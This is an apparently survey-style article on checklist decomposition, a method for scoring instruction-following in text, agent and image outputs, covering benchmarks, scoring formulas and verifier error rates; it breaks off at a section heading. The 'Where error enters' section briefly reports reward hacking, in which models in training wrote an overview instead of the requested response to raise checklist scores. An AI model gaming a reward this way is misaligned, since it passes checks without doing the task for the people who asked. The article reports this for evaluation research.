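# Checklist decomposition as a way to verify that an AI followed instructions

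## How an instruction becomes a list of yes/no questions

Checklist decomposition is a method for judging whether an AI system followed an instruction. A person or a language model splits the instruction into a checklist of short yes/no questions, called items. Another model, the verifier (which many papers call a judge), answers each item about the system's output, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The output can be text, a picture or the recorded actions of an agent, which is a system that operates software for a user. Researchers use the scores to compare systems and, since 2025, as rewards in training.

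The usual alternative is a single grade for the whole response. In *INFOBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 test instructions, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) gave raters a five-point scale on which a 3 meant the response was related to the request but lacked critical details or contained inaccuracies. A 3 doesn't show which part of a long instruction the system failed to follow. Raters also disagree about how many points to deduct for a partial failure. When three experts judged the same responses both ways, their agreement about which of two systems had done better was 0.28 with single grades and 0.53 with yes/no items, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

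### The four steps

One of the harder InFoBench instructions asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and the response must end with a two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and key points.

The first step is to extract the requirements, including implicit ones, which the user expects but did not state. A prompt in *RubricBench* (2026) instructs a model to isolate every constraint and gives answering all the sub-questions as an example of an implicit one. The next step is to phrase each requirement as a question that is answered "yes" if the output meets it. Here are the eight hotel items in shortened form. Qin and colleagues gave all of them to a model, and the last column marks which ones code could check instead.

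| Item | Question | Could code settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the text include hotel reviews? | No |
| 2 | Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers? | Yes, from the customer numbers |
| 3 | Is each review just one sentence long? | Mostly |
| 4 | Are five positive and five negative? | No |
| 5 | Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number? | Yes |
| 6 | Does a summary follow the reviews? | No |
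| 7 | Is the summary two sentences long? | Mostly |
| 8 | Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points? | No |

Designers of checklists want items to be atomic, meaning that each checks only one fact. Even this carefully made list falls a little short. Item 2 combines the number of reviews with the number of customers, so a "no" doesn't show which was wrong. The items also overlap, so a response with only nine reviews fails both the item on the count and the item on the five-and-five split.

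In the third step, the verifier answers the questions. Qin and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes only if the text met the condition entirely, so a single review of two sentences is enough for a "no" on item 3. They asked the items one after another and kept the earlier answers in view. They left the original instruction out of the prompt because they hypothesized that the items already contained everything in it. That is a lot to assume, because without the instruction the verifier can't notice a requirement that nobody turned into an item. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that use a personal computer, supplies the task instruction with each item and runs the verifier separately for every item. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, also runs the verifier separately for every item, to keep the impression made by one criterion from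 affecting the judgement of another.

Some methods let the verifier decline to answer a question. Rao and Callison-Burch allow "cannot assess", and *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) has the verifier abstain when an agent's log holds too little evidence. The score can then depend heavily on how the formula treats unanswered questions. Suppose the ten reviews are perfect and the summary is missing. InFoBench counts absent information as a "no", so the response fails items 6, 7 and 8 and gets 5/8, or 0.625. If the verifier instead sets aside the two questions about the missing summary's length and content, the same response gets 5/6, or 0.83.

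### Combining the answers

The last step is to calculate the scores. If one review is two sentences long and everything else is right, seven of the eight answers are yes. The partial-credit score, which is the share of items answered yes, is then 7/8 = 0.875. The strict pass score, which requires a yes on every item, is 0.

Both numbers describe the same text, but published results can look quite different depending on which one a paper leads with. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported both. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual requirements but followed all of them in only 76.9% of the prompts. For the weaker PaLM 2 S, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%. Each prompt had only one to three requirements, and the gap can be wider with a longer list.

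Weights change the score again. Give each item a weight w, and let v be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The weighted share is then

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If the one-sentence rule weighs 3 and the other seven items weigh 1 each, the hotel response's score drops from 0.875 to 7/10 = 0.70. If the rule weighs only 0.5, the score rises to 7/7.5, or about 0.93. Often a language model chooses the weights. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a model rates each item's importance from 0 to 100. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights for things the output should not do. Suppose the original eight items weigh 1 each and a new item with weight −1 covers chatter outside the reviews and summary. If the response also opens with a greeting, it scores (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75, because only positive weights count in the denominator.

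*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines a checklist so that a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. Its training signal, however, is a weighted average, and its verifier grades each item from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. Training therefore optimizes a different quantity from the one in the definition. Partial credit is practical for training because a model that never gets everything right would otherwise score zero every time.

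To combine results across instructions, Qin and colleagues divide the total number of yes answers by the total number of checklist items, so a long checklist counts for more than a short one. Suppose we combine the hotel response with a perfect response to an easier InFoBench instruction, which asks for a questionnaire for hotel guests and has three checklist items. Pooling the items gives 10/11, or 0.91. Averaging the two scores, as *MyPCBench* does across its tasks, gives 0.94.

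These rules are harder to apply to agents because much of what happens is outside the agent's control. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore separate a weighted share for how well the agent worked from a yes/no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login page can earn full marks on the first and fail the second. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* describes the reverse problem, in a case where the log supports a yes on all nine items but the finished file fails the official test. One version of its scoring adds the official result as an extra item, so a run that fails the test can't get a perfect score.

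### Items that a program can settle

A program check is a short piece of code that determines exactly whether a response satisfies a checklist item. Zhou and colleagues built their whole benchmark from requirements that code can check. It has 25 types of requirement, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, spread over 541 prompts. Code is useful for these items because language models have been weak at judging them. When Qin and colleagues used GPT-4 as a verifier, it accepted a 17-character string as having 20 characters.

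In the hotel example, code can count the reviews by looking for "CUSTOMER" and a number at the start of each one. Counting sentences is nearly as easy, although a program that splits the text at every full stop could miscount a review that mentions "St. Pancras". A model, rather than code, should judge whether a review is positive.

A check written in code applies its rule exactly, but the rule may not quite match what the user meant. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that had to end with a set postscript. If a model writes the postscript in bold, a plain text match rejects it because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. This is a false fail, a "no" to an item that the output met. They added a looser test that tries eight versions of each response, with every combination of the bold marks, the first line and the last line kept or removed, and passes the response if any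 version passes. But removing the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit, which produces a false pass, a "yes" to an item that the output did not meet.

Some systems mix the two methods. *VerIF* (2025) sends length, format and keyword requirements to code and everything else to a model. The code and the model each return 1 only if all their requirements are met, and the system then averages or multiplies the two results. For the hotel response with one long review, the code returns 0 and the model returns 1. The average is 0.5 and the product is 0, so choosing how to combine the results is again a choice between partial credit and a strict pass.

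### Who writes the items

Experts wrote the InFoBench items. One specialist drafted each instruction with its questions, another checked them, and both had to agree that the questions were atomic and clear. Writing items this way is slow and expensive. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations (included in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026).

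Having a model write the list from the instruction alone is far cheaper. Rosset and colleagues do this for agents, and require the model to write the list before it sees the trajectory, the record of what the agent did and saw. When a single model call both wrote the list and scored the agent against it, the criteria were tailored to what the agent had done. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training agents to use computers, also has the questions about the request written before scoring begins. A model that reads only the instruction can still invent demands, which Rosset and colleagues call "phantom criteria". If the hotel list gained an item on whether the reviews mention the hotel's location, a response that ignored the location would fall from 7/8 to 7/9, or 0.78, even though the instruction didn't require it.

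A model can also draft items after seeing sample answers of varying quality. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* does this to list the ways a response might fail. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) argue that a list fixed in advance cannot anticipate all the ways a long task can succeed or fail, so they let the model read finished trajectories. The model proposes criteria from the instruction, then adds more after each attempt to cover sub-goals the attempt revealed and mistakes the agent made.

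This design is closer to Rosset and colleagues' than it seems, though it resembles the practice they warn against. Gandhi and colleagues merge the proposals from six attempts at the same task into one list and score all six against it, which makes it hard for the list to favor any one attempt. Rosset and colleagues do go back to the trajectory after writing their list, to look for side effects that nobody could fully list beforehand, such as an unrequested product in the shopping cart.

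### Related methods and history

A rubric is a list of graded criteria, often weighted, that may go beyond what the instruction says. A checklist is the simplest kind of rubric. A holistic verdict is a single judgement of the whole output, made without a checklist. A pairwise preference records only which of two outputs is better. The judge doesn't need a numerical scale, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems, and the result doesn't show which requirement the losing output missed. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), yes/no criteria remove both the scale and the need to compare outputs directly.

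The method grew out of tests for summaries. After two groups had tried fill-in-the-blank questions in 2019, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had one model write questions about a summary and another answer them twice, once from the summary and once from the source article. Differing answers pointed to an error. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) published a similar test, *FEQA*, a month later. These questions came from the output, so they could expose a false statement but not an omission. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, applied the idea to images and took the questions from the user's prompt, so the test could also detect missing objects. InFoBench applied the approach to text in January 2024, two months after Zhou and colleagues published checks that a program could run. In July 2025, *Checklists Are Better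 Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* turned checklist scores into a training reward, the first work to do so as far as its authors knew. The same year, WebJudge extended the approach to agents with a verifier that extracts the key points of a web task before judging the attempt. In 2026, Rosset and colleagues, *MyPCBench* and *NorthCUA Technical Report* introduced itemised lists for computer use.

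### Where error enters

Errors can come from the list, the verifier or pressure to score well. The hotel list has no item against repetition, so five copies of one positive review and five of one negative review could pass all eight items. This is a failure of coverage, the share of the real requirements that the checklist contains. Even with a complete list, the verifier can wrongly pass or fail a response on an item. When the score is used as a reward, the policy (the model in training) may find ways to raise it without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports a probable case from early experiments, in which models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The team then added an item to every list asking whether the response addressed the request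 directly, without off-topic material, and suited its context.

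## The mathematics of splitting one verdict into many

Averaging several noisy answers usually gives a steadier score than relying on one, but it also gives partial credit to a response that failed part of the instruction. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses only basic probability to work out when the added steadiness outweighs the effect of this partial credit, as part of asking whether checklist scores make a better training reward than holistic verdicts.

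### Error rates and targets

A holistic verifier gives one yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. Its true positive rate, p, is the probability that it passes a response that meets every requirement. Its true negative rate, q, is the probability that it rejects a response that doesn't, so its false positive rate is 1 − q. A checklist verifier judges each item separately, so its true positive rate, p′, is the probability of a "yes" to an item the response meets, and its true negative rate, q′, is the probability of a "no" to an item the response doesn't meet.

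The right score for a checklist of K items can be defined in two ways. The strict target is 1 if the response truly meets all K items and 0 otherwise. The partial-credit target is the share of items it truly meets. Dash and colleagues call the difference between them the relaxation gap, written Δ. For the hotel response with one overlong review, the strict target is 0 and the partial-credit target is 0.875, so the gap is 0.875. The gap is zero when a response meets every item or none.

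They treat the strict target as the ideal because their test counts only complete success. That choice affects everything below. For someone who values seven items out of eight at 0.875, the gap isn't an error.

### Why the paper compares training updates

In the kind of training they study, the model writes a response, receives a score and adjusts its parameters. The adjustment is (score − baseline) × direction. The direction is the parameter change that makes that response more likely, and the baseline is a reference score for the prompt. The ideal update uses the strict target as the score, and the real one uses the verifier's output. When we subtract one from the other, the baseline cancels:

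real update − ideal update = (verifier's score − strict target) × direction

The direction is the same for both methods, so the method whose score has the smaller expected squared error also gives the closer update. The result therefore also applies when the scores aren't used for training. The expected squared error is the variance (how much the score scatters around its own average) plus the square of the bias (how far that average is from the target).

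A judge's bias distorts scores even in ordinary benchmarks. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that accepts 30% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones. With this judge, a system that truly succeeds half the time would score 60% on average and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 84%, so a real difference of 40 points would appear as 24.

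Variance may do less lasting damage in training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) modelled training with random verifier errors and found that the model improves if p + q − 1 is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. While it stays positive, noise mainly changes the speed of learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reached broadly similar conclusions, although random errors also lowered final accuracy when the training budget was fixed. Partial credit is a different problem because it changes the training objective.

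### How averaging reduces noise

Count a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0. If the verifier says yes with probability m, the variance of its answer is m(1 − m), which is never more than 1/4. When errors are independent, the variance of the sum of K answers is the sum of their variances, so it is at most K/4. Dividing the sum by K to get an average divides the variance by K²:

variance of the average ≤ (K/4) / K² = 1/(4K)

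For eight items, the limit on the variance is 1/32, or about 0.03, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. Both figures are worst cases. An item that the verifier answers correctly 95% of the time has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the average of eight such items has a variance of about 0.006.

A checklist averages out less noise when its items have unequal weights. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weighted list averages out as much noise as an equally weighted list of (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) items. If one hotel item weighs 3 and the other seven weigh 1 each, this comes to 100/16, so the eight items average out as much noise as 6.25 equally weighted ones.

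The benefit also depends on asking different questions. Repeating one question to the same model achieves little, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between about 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model.

### When errors are correlated

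The verifier can also get different questions wrong for the same reason. For two of the hotel items, it has to work out where each review starts and ends, to count all the reviews in one and the positive and negative ones in the other. If it misreads a boundary, it could get both items wrong. A good general impression could also make it more likely to answer "yes" to several items.

Let V be the variance of one answer and r the correlation between any two. The variance of the sum now contains K variances of V and K(K − 1) covariances of rV. Dividing by K² gives

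variance of the average = V × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If each item's score has variance V, the average of eight independent items has variance V/8, or 0.125V. If every pair of items has correlation r = 0.5, the variance is 4.5V/8, or about 0.56V, so half of the reduction is lost. Adding more items can't bring the variance below rV, which here is 0.5V.

There is little evidence on how large r is for real checklists. The closest measurement is in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), where Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-item checklists. Errors on different items had an average correlation of only 0.063, but the number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 for independent errors. The answers repeated checklist sentences word for word, so the task was closer to spotting sentences than to judging facts, and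 r could well be higher on ordinary instructions.

Two other studies measured related correlations. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined models that graded essays on several traits and found that the correlation left over between trait scores averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. That figure describes scores, not errors on yes/no items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave the same items to nine models from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about two independent ones. This result is about adding verifiers rather than items, but the formula is the same.

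Here is what each value of r would mean for a checklist of eight items:

| Correlation r | Source of the value | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumption of independence | 0.125V | 8 |
| 0.063 | Zhu, errors on different items | 0.18V | 5.6 |
| 0.26 | *LLM Judges as Raters*, essay traits | 0.35V | 2.8 |
| 0.39 | Kohli, different models on one item | 0.47V | 2.1 |
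| 0.5 | Example above | 0.56V | 1.8 |

### When a checklist beats a single verdict

The main theorem in *Soft-SVeRL* gives two conditions, one for fully compliant responses and one for all others. If errors are independent, each condition guarantees that the checklist's expected squared error is no larger than the holistic verifier's.

For a fully compliant response, the checklist's expected squared error is no higher than the holistic verdict's if p′ ≥ p, meaning that the verifier recognises a met item at least as reliably as the holistic verifier recognises a fully correct response. A holistic verdict is wrong by 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected squared error is 1 − p. The checklist's is (1 − p′)² + p′(1 − p′)/K, which is never more than 1 − p′. With four items and p′ = 0.95, it is 0.014, compared with 0.05 for a holistic verifier that is also right 95% of the time. Partial credit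 does no harm here because the fraction of items met and the correct verdict are both 1.

If the response fails at least one item, the strict target is 0 and any credit is an error. The holistic verifier's expected squared error is 1 − q. The checklist's average score is 1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ, and all of it is bias. Adding the worst-case variance gives the second condition:

(1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

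With four items and a verifier that is right 95% of the time on both met and unmet items, a response that meets one item has a Δ of 0.25 and an average score of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. Squaring the score gives 0.076, and adding 1/16 gives 0.138. The guarantee therefore holds if the holistic verifier wrongly passes at least 13.8% of bad responses, which means it rejects at most about 86% of them. If the response meets three items, the average score is 0.725 and the left side rises to 0.588, so the guarantee holds only if the holistic verifier rejects at most about 41% of bad responses.

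| Items met, out of four | Average checklist score | Guarantee holds if the holistic verifier rejects at most | Same limit with the exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 94% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.275 | 86% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 69% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.725 | 41% | 46% |

The last column uses the actual variance, 0.0475/4, instead of the worst-case variance. Above those limits, the checklist is the less accurate score. So partial credit misleads most on near misses, and a holistic verifier that rejects only half of them is closer to the strict target than a checklist whose items are 95% accurate.

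A better item verifier wouldn't fix this. Even if the verifier judges every item correctly, the near miss scores exactly 0.75, and its squared error is still 0.56. A longer list makes the problem worse. A response that misses one item out of eight has a gap of 0.875, and the limit in the theorem drops to 27%. Dash and colleagues prove that no number of items can compensate once the bias is too large.

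They also checked a simpler condition that compares only the biases. For a failed response, it requires (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ ≤ q′ − q. They report that 81.5% of sampled responses satisfied the version of the condition that applied to them. This is less reassuring than it looks because, with the error rates they measured for the smaller of their two verifiers, a failed response qualifies only if its gap is at most about 0.09. A response that meets one item would have a gap that small only if the list had at least eleven items, and the IFEval prompts they took as their model have one to three requirements. The failed responses that qualified therefore probably met none of their items.

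There are two reasons not to read the theorem as a case against partial credit. First, it assumes that the holistic verifier rejects all bad responses at the same rate. A real one probably rejects near misses less often than obvious failures, which would favour the checklist in the cases where it looks worst. Second, the theorem measures distance from the strict update, and that update can be useless. If the baseline is the average score of a group of attempts and every attempt fails, every strict score equals the baseline and the strict update is zero.

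### What strict scoring does instead

Requiring every item to pass removes the gap but produces many more false fails. With eight items, each judged correctly 95% of the time and independently, a fully compliant response passes with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. To pass 95% of compliant responses, the verifier would need about 99.4% accuracy on each item. A response that violates one item passes only if the verifier gets that item wrong and the other seven right, with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁷, or about 3.5%.

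Strict scoring has a much larger squared error than partial credit on compliant responses (0.34 against 0.008) and a much smaller one on responses that miss one item (0.035 against 0.71). If every response either complies fully or misses one item, strict scoring has the lower average error when fewer than about two thirds of the responses comply fully.

Often what matters is which of two responses gets the higher score. Compare a fully compliant response with one that misses a single item, under the same assumptions:

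| Scoring rule | Compliant response scores higher | Tie | Near miss scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 72% | 22% | 5% |
| Strict pass | 64% | 35% | 1% |

Partial credit picks the right response more often, but it also picks the wrong one more often. Strict scoring leaves more ties.

Correlated errors make a partial-credit average noisier, but they can help a strict pass, because when errors cluster on a few responses, more responses have none. If the verifier's mistakes on a compliant response always came together, that response would pass 95% of the time instead of 66%. The near miss would still pass at most 5% of the time, because it passes only if the verifier makes a mistake on the item it failed.

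Some scoring rules fall between strict and partial-credit scoring. One version of the reward in *Soft-SVeRL* gives 1 for a strict pass and otherwise multiplies the partial-credit score by a constant. With a constant of 0.5, the hotel response with one long review would get 0.44 instead of 0.875. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only when the response meets every criterion in it. If the five items about the reviews form one group and the three about the summary form another, the same response gets no credit for the first group and scores 3/8, or 0.375.

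### The list itself

All of these calculations assume the checklist is correct and complete. The strict target is defined as a "yes" to every item, so the equations have no term for a requirement the list omits or an item the user never wanted. Gupta and Joshi treat a badly specified rubric as a separate error from a wrong verdict, and point out that a better judge fixes only the wrong verdicts. They also note that the theory covers random errors but not yet errors that a model can learn to trigger.

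If the checklist has no item against repetition, the hotel response that consists of two reviews, each copied five times, can have a strict target of 1 and a gap of 0. With a perfect verifier, its bias and variance are also 0.

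## Images: checking pictures against their prompts

An image prompt is usually short and names most of what the picture should contain, so its requirements are easier to list in full than those of a long text instruction. Checking the items is harder, because the verifier must first recognize what the picture shows.

### How TIFA scores a picture

TIFA, introduced by Hu and colleagues in 2023, brought question lists to images. It gives GPT-3 fifteen worked examples and has it process each prompt in one pass. GPT-3 extracts the prompt's elements (objects, actions, descriptions and relations), assigns each to one of 12 categories, such as animal, color or counting, and writes two questions about it. The answer to the first should be "yes" if the picture is faithful. For the second, the verifier chooses from a few options, and the correct answer is the element itself.

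One of their examples is the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", which has six elements:

| Element | Yes/no question | Second question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | Is this a dog? | What animal is in the picture? | Dog |
| beach | Is this a beach? | What type of place is this? | Beach |
| ocean | Is there an ocean? | What type of place is this? | Ocean |
| standing | Is the dog standing? | What is the dog doing? | Standing |
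| wet | Is the dog wet? | Is the dog wet or dry? | Wet |
| next to | Is the dog next to the ocean? | Is the dog next to or in the ocean? | Next to |

A second model, UnifiedQA, then filters the questions. It answers each one from the prompt's text alone, once by choosing from the options and once in its own words. A question stays on the list only if both answers agree closely enough with GPT-3's. In the wet-dog list, "What type of place is this?" appears twice with different right answers. UnifiedQA's answer in its own words can't match both, so the filter removes at least one of them. When people checked 1,000 questions that had passed the filter, they found only 7 unreasonable.

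Finally, a model that can interpret images answers the questions about the picture, and the score is the share it answers correctly. Suppose eleven of the twelve wet-dog questions remain and the picture shows a dry dog. Both questions about wetness fail, so the score is 9/11, or 0.82. If there is no dog, the eight questions about the dog, its posture, its wetness and its position should all fail, for a score of 3/11, or 0.27.

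Hu and colleagues used the method to build a benchmark of 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. To test the scores, they asked twenty graduate students to rate how well 800 pictures matched their prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, where 1 means two measures put the pictures in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. CLIPScore, an older measure, reached 0.33. It turns the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are, so it gives one figure for the whole picture and is poor at counting. Even with the weakest of five verifiers, TIFA reached 0.49.

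The students also answered some of the questions themselves. They agreed with one another more on these answers (0.88) than on the ratings (0.67), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The best verifier, mPLUG, matched their answers 84.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues calculated that when mPLUG marked a picture down, the picture was at fault more than three quarters of the time. That calculation doesn't cover false passes, which a second study found to be a bigger problem than false fails.

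### Davidsonian Scene Graph

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, argued that a good set of questions has four properties, which they illustrated with a prompt for a blue motorcycle parked by doors with chipped paint:

- Every question is atomic. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" asks about two facts, so a "no" could mean the wrong color or no motorcycle.
- The questions cover everything in the prompt and add nothing to it.
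- No question repeats another. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" give the motorcycle double weight.
- The list records which questions depend on others. "Is the motorcycle blue?" only makes sense if there is a motorcycle.

The name comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1960s inspired the idea of breaking a sentence into simple propositions that together make up its whole meaning.

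A language model builds the list in three steps. It first turns the prompt into short entries, each naming an entity, an attribute of an entity, a relation between two entities, or a global feature such as bright lighting. The motorcycle prompt could give five entries: motorcycle; doors; motorcycle, blue; doors, paint-chipped; motorcycle, parked by, doors. The model then rewrites each entry as a yes/no question. Finally, it records which entries depend on which, so "blue" points back to the motorcycle, and "parked by" to both the motorcycle and the doors. The result is a graph with questions as nodes and dependencies as arrows. Cho and colleagues found that three separate steps worked better than one, partly because they could fit more than 20 worked examples into each separate step but fewer than 10 into a combined one.

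The dependencies matter because verifiers can give contradictory answers. One model, shown a picture for the prompt "A car playing soccer", answered that there was no car and then that the car was playing soccer. With the graph, a "no" to the first question settles every question that depends on it.

Suppose a picture shows the chipped doors but no motorcycle, and the verifier says that the missing motorcycle is blue. If the formula ignores the graph, the picture gets credit for the doors, the chipped paint and the color, or 3/5. If it counts every dependent question as a "no", the score is 2/5. If it drops the dependent questions, only three remain and the score is 2/3. Cho and colleagues tried all three rules with PaLI, the best of their verifiers:

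| Treatment of dependent questions | Agreement with people, per question | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as "no" | 73.8% | 0.571 |
| Drop them | 71.4% | 0.561 |
| Ignore the graph | 65.2% | 0.570 |

The graph made individual answers much more reliable but left the correlation almost unchanged, probably because the contradictory answers come from pictures that have already lost credit for a missing object. Correcting those answers lowers some poor scores further without changing the order much. Someone could therefore rank pictures without the graph but would need it to find out what went wrong in one.

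### Auditing the questions

Experts checked the questions for 30 prompts. They judged 96.5% of the Davidsonian Scene Graph questions atomic, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and 97.5% unique, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. When GPT-3.5 repeated the uniqueness check on 160 prompts, the gap was smaller, at 90.5% against 73.4%.

The new questions also covered every element that human annotators had found in the 30 prompts, and 92.2% of the questions matched one of those elements. Some of the others were not clearly wrong. For a prompt about giraffes in "their enclosure", one question was whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes, which a picture can't show.

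The uniqueness result partly reflects Hu and colleagues' decision to write two questions about each element to make the score depend less on wording. If every element kept both questions, the repetition wouldn't favor any of them. But the filter removes questions unevenly, so in the wet-dog example the dog counts twice and either the beach or the ocean counts only once.

### Why TIFA did worse the second time

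With PaLI as the verifier, the Davidsonian Scene Graph questions correlated with human ratings at about 0.57, compared with 0.43 for TIFA's questions. But with InstructBLIP as the verifier, TIFA's questions were slightly ahead, at 0.46 against 0.44.

The result with mPLUG, the verifier from the original TIFA study, is more puzzling. TIFA's correlation was 0.60 in that study but only 0.35 in Cho and colleagues' study. Both studies used the same 160 prompts and the same five image models, and Cho and colleagues reused the published pictures for at least four of those models. However, they collected new ratings from paid contractors, and they warn that the original correlations don't carry over because the raters were different.

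If the new ratings were simply noisier, every measure should have dropped, but some of them rose. METEOR and ROUGE-L, two measures that compare the prompt with an automatic caption of the picture, did slightly better with the new raters:

| Measure | Original ratings | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA with mPLUG | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| CLIPScore | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | 0.34 |

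The original instructions are a better explanation. Hu and colleagues told the students to count the elements of the prompt that each picture missed and base its rating on the count. For example, a picture that missed more than half of the elements got a 2. If an object was absent, its attributes and relations counted as missed too. The students also saw all five pictures for a prompt together, which made them easier to rank. Their ratings were close to checklist scores worked out by hand, so it isn't surprising that an automatic checklist matched them well. If the contractors relied more on a general impression, the same checklist would match their ratings less well.

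Neither study tested this directly, but the 0.60 probably overstates how well TIFA predicts what people think of a picture when nobody has told them to count elements.

### What the verifiers of 2023 got wrong

PaLI's 73.8% agreement with people averages over very different kinds of question. The first column of numbers below covers pictures from three image models. The other two columns show how often PaLI and people answered "yes" about pictures from one of those models, a version of Google's Imagen.

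| Kind of item | Agreement | "Yes" from PaLI | "Yes" from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 83.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| Whole objects | 82.6% | 85.3% | 74.3% |
| Count | 67.4% | 80.1% | 49.7% |
| Style | 21.1% | 77.6% | 17.6% |
| Text in the picture | 13.7% | 70.6% | 1.8% |

On questions about text, all three verifiers agreed with people less than 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing on a yes/no question. PaLI almost always answered "yes" if the picture contained any writing. Some disagreements came from different readings of the question. When asked whether a sign said "no dogs", people took it to mean that the sign said only that. Adding a program that reads text raised PaLI's agreement on the prompts about text from 60.3% to 66.8%. (These figures are higher than the one in the table because the prompts also led to questions about things other than text.) Adding an object detector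 for counting slightly lowered agreement.

Since most of the errors were false passes, the scores were too high. PaLI gave the three image models between 80% and 84%, and people gave them between 59% and 66%. The overall ranking was the same, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 last. But on the counting prompts, PaLI put the three models in exactly the opposite order from people, although the differences were only two or three points.

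The type of prompt also explains why PaLI looks worse here than mPLUG did in the TIFA study. PaLI agreed with people 87.9% of the time on TIFA's own prompts, but 47.6% of the time on prompts that real users had written for image generators. A verifier's accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the questions.

### Visual verifiers in 2026

Newer models are much better at the simpler items. For *GenOlympiad*, a benchmark of 801 very difficult picture prompts, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers with the majority answer of three people. On easy questions, such as whether a picture shows many dice, the two agreed 94.7% of the time. Asking the model three times and taking a vote raised this only to 95.3%, which fits the earlier finding that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

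Precise counts and positions remain difficult. On 117 harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people only 68.4% of the time when it answered directly. Hu, Bell and Zheng raised this to 91.5% by breaking the questions down further. To count dice, their system draws a box around each one, asks the model whether the boxes are right, and tries again if they aren't. A short program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers on the dice, so the model never has to count. The method needs many model calls, with an average of 59.5 per picture.

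Stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. This suggests that a model that checks text very reliably may be less dependable with images.

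Harder tests give similar results. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, perception errors caused 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in each of three runs, before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model.

A second verifier is more likely to help on easy questions than on hard ones. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, includes 518 items that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Only two of these were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models, so a second model would often catch the first one's mistake. On the harder tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when at least five models failed, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so a second model could easily confirm the first one's mistake.

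### How GenEval drifted away from human judgement

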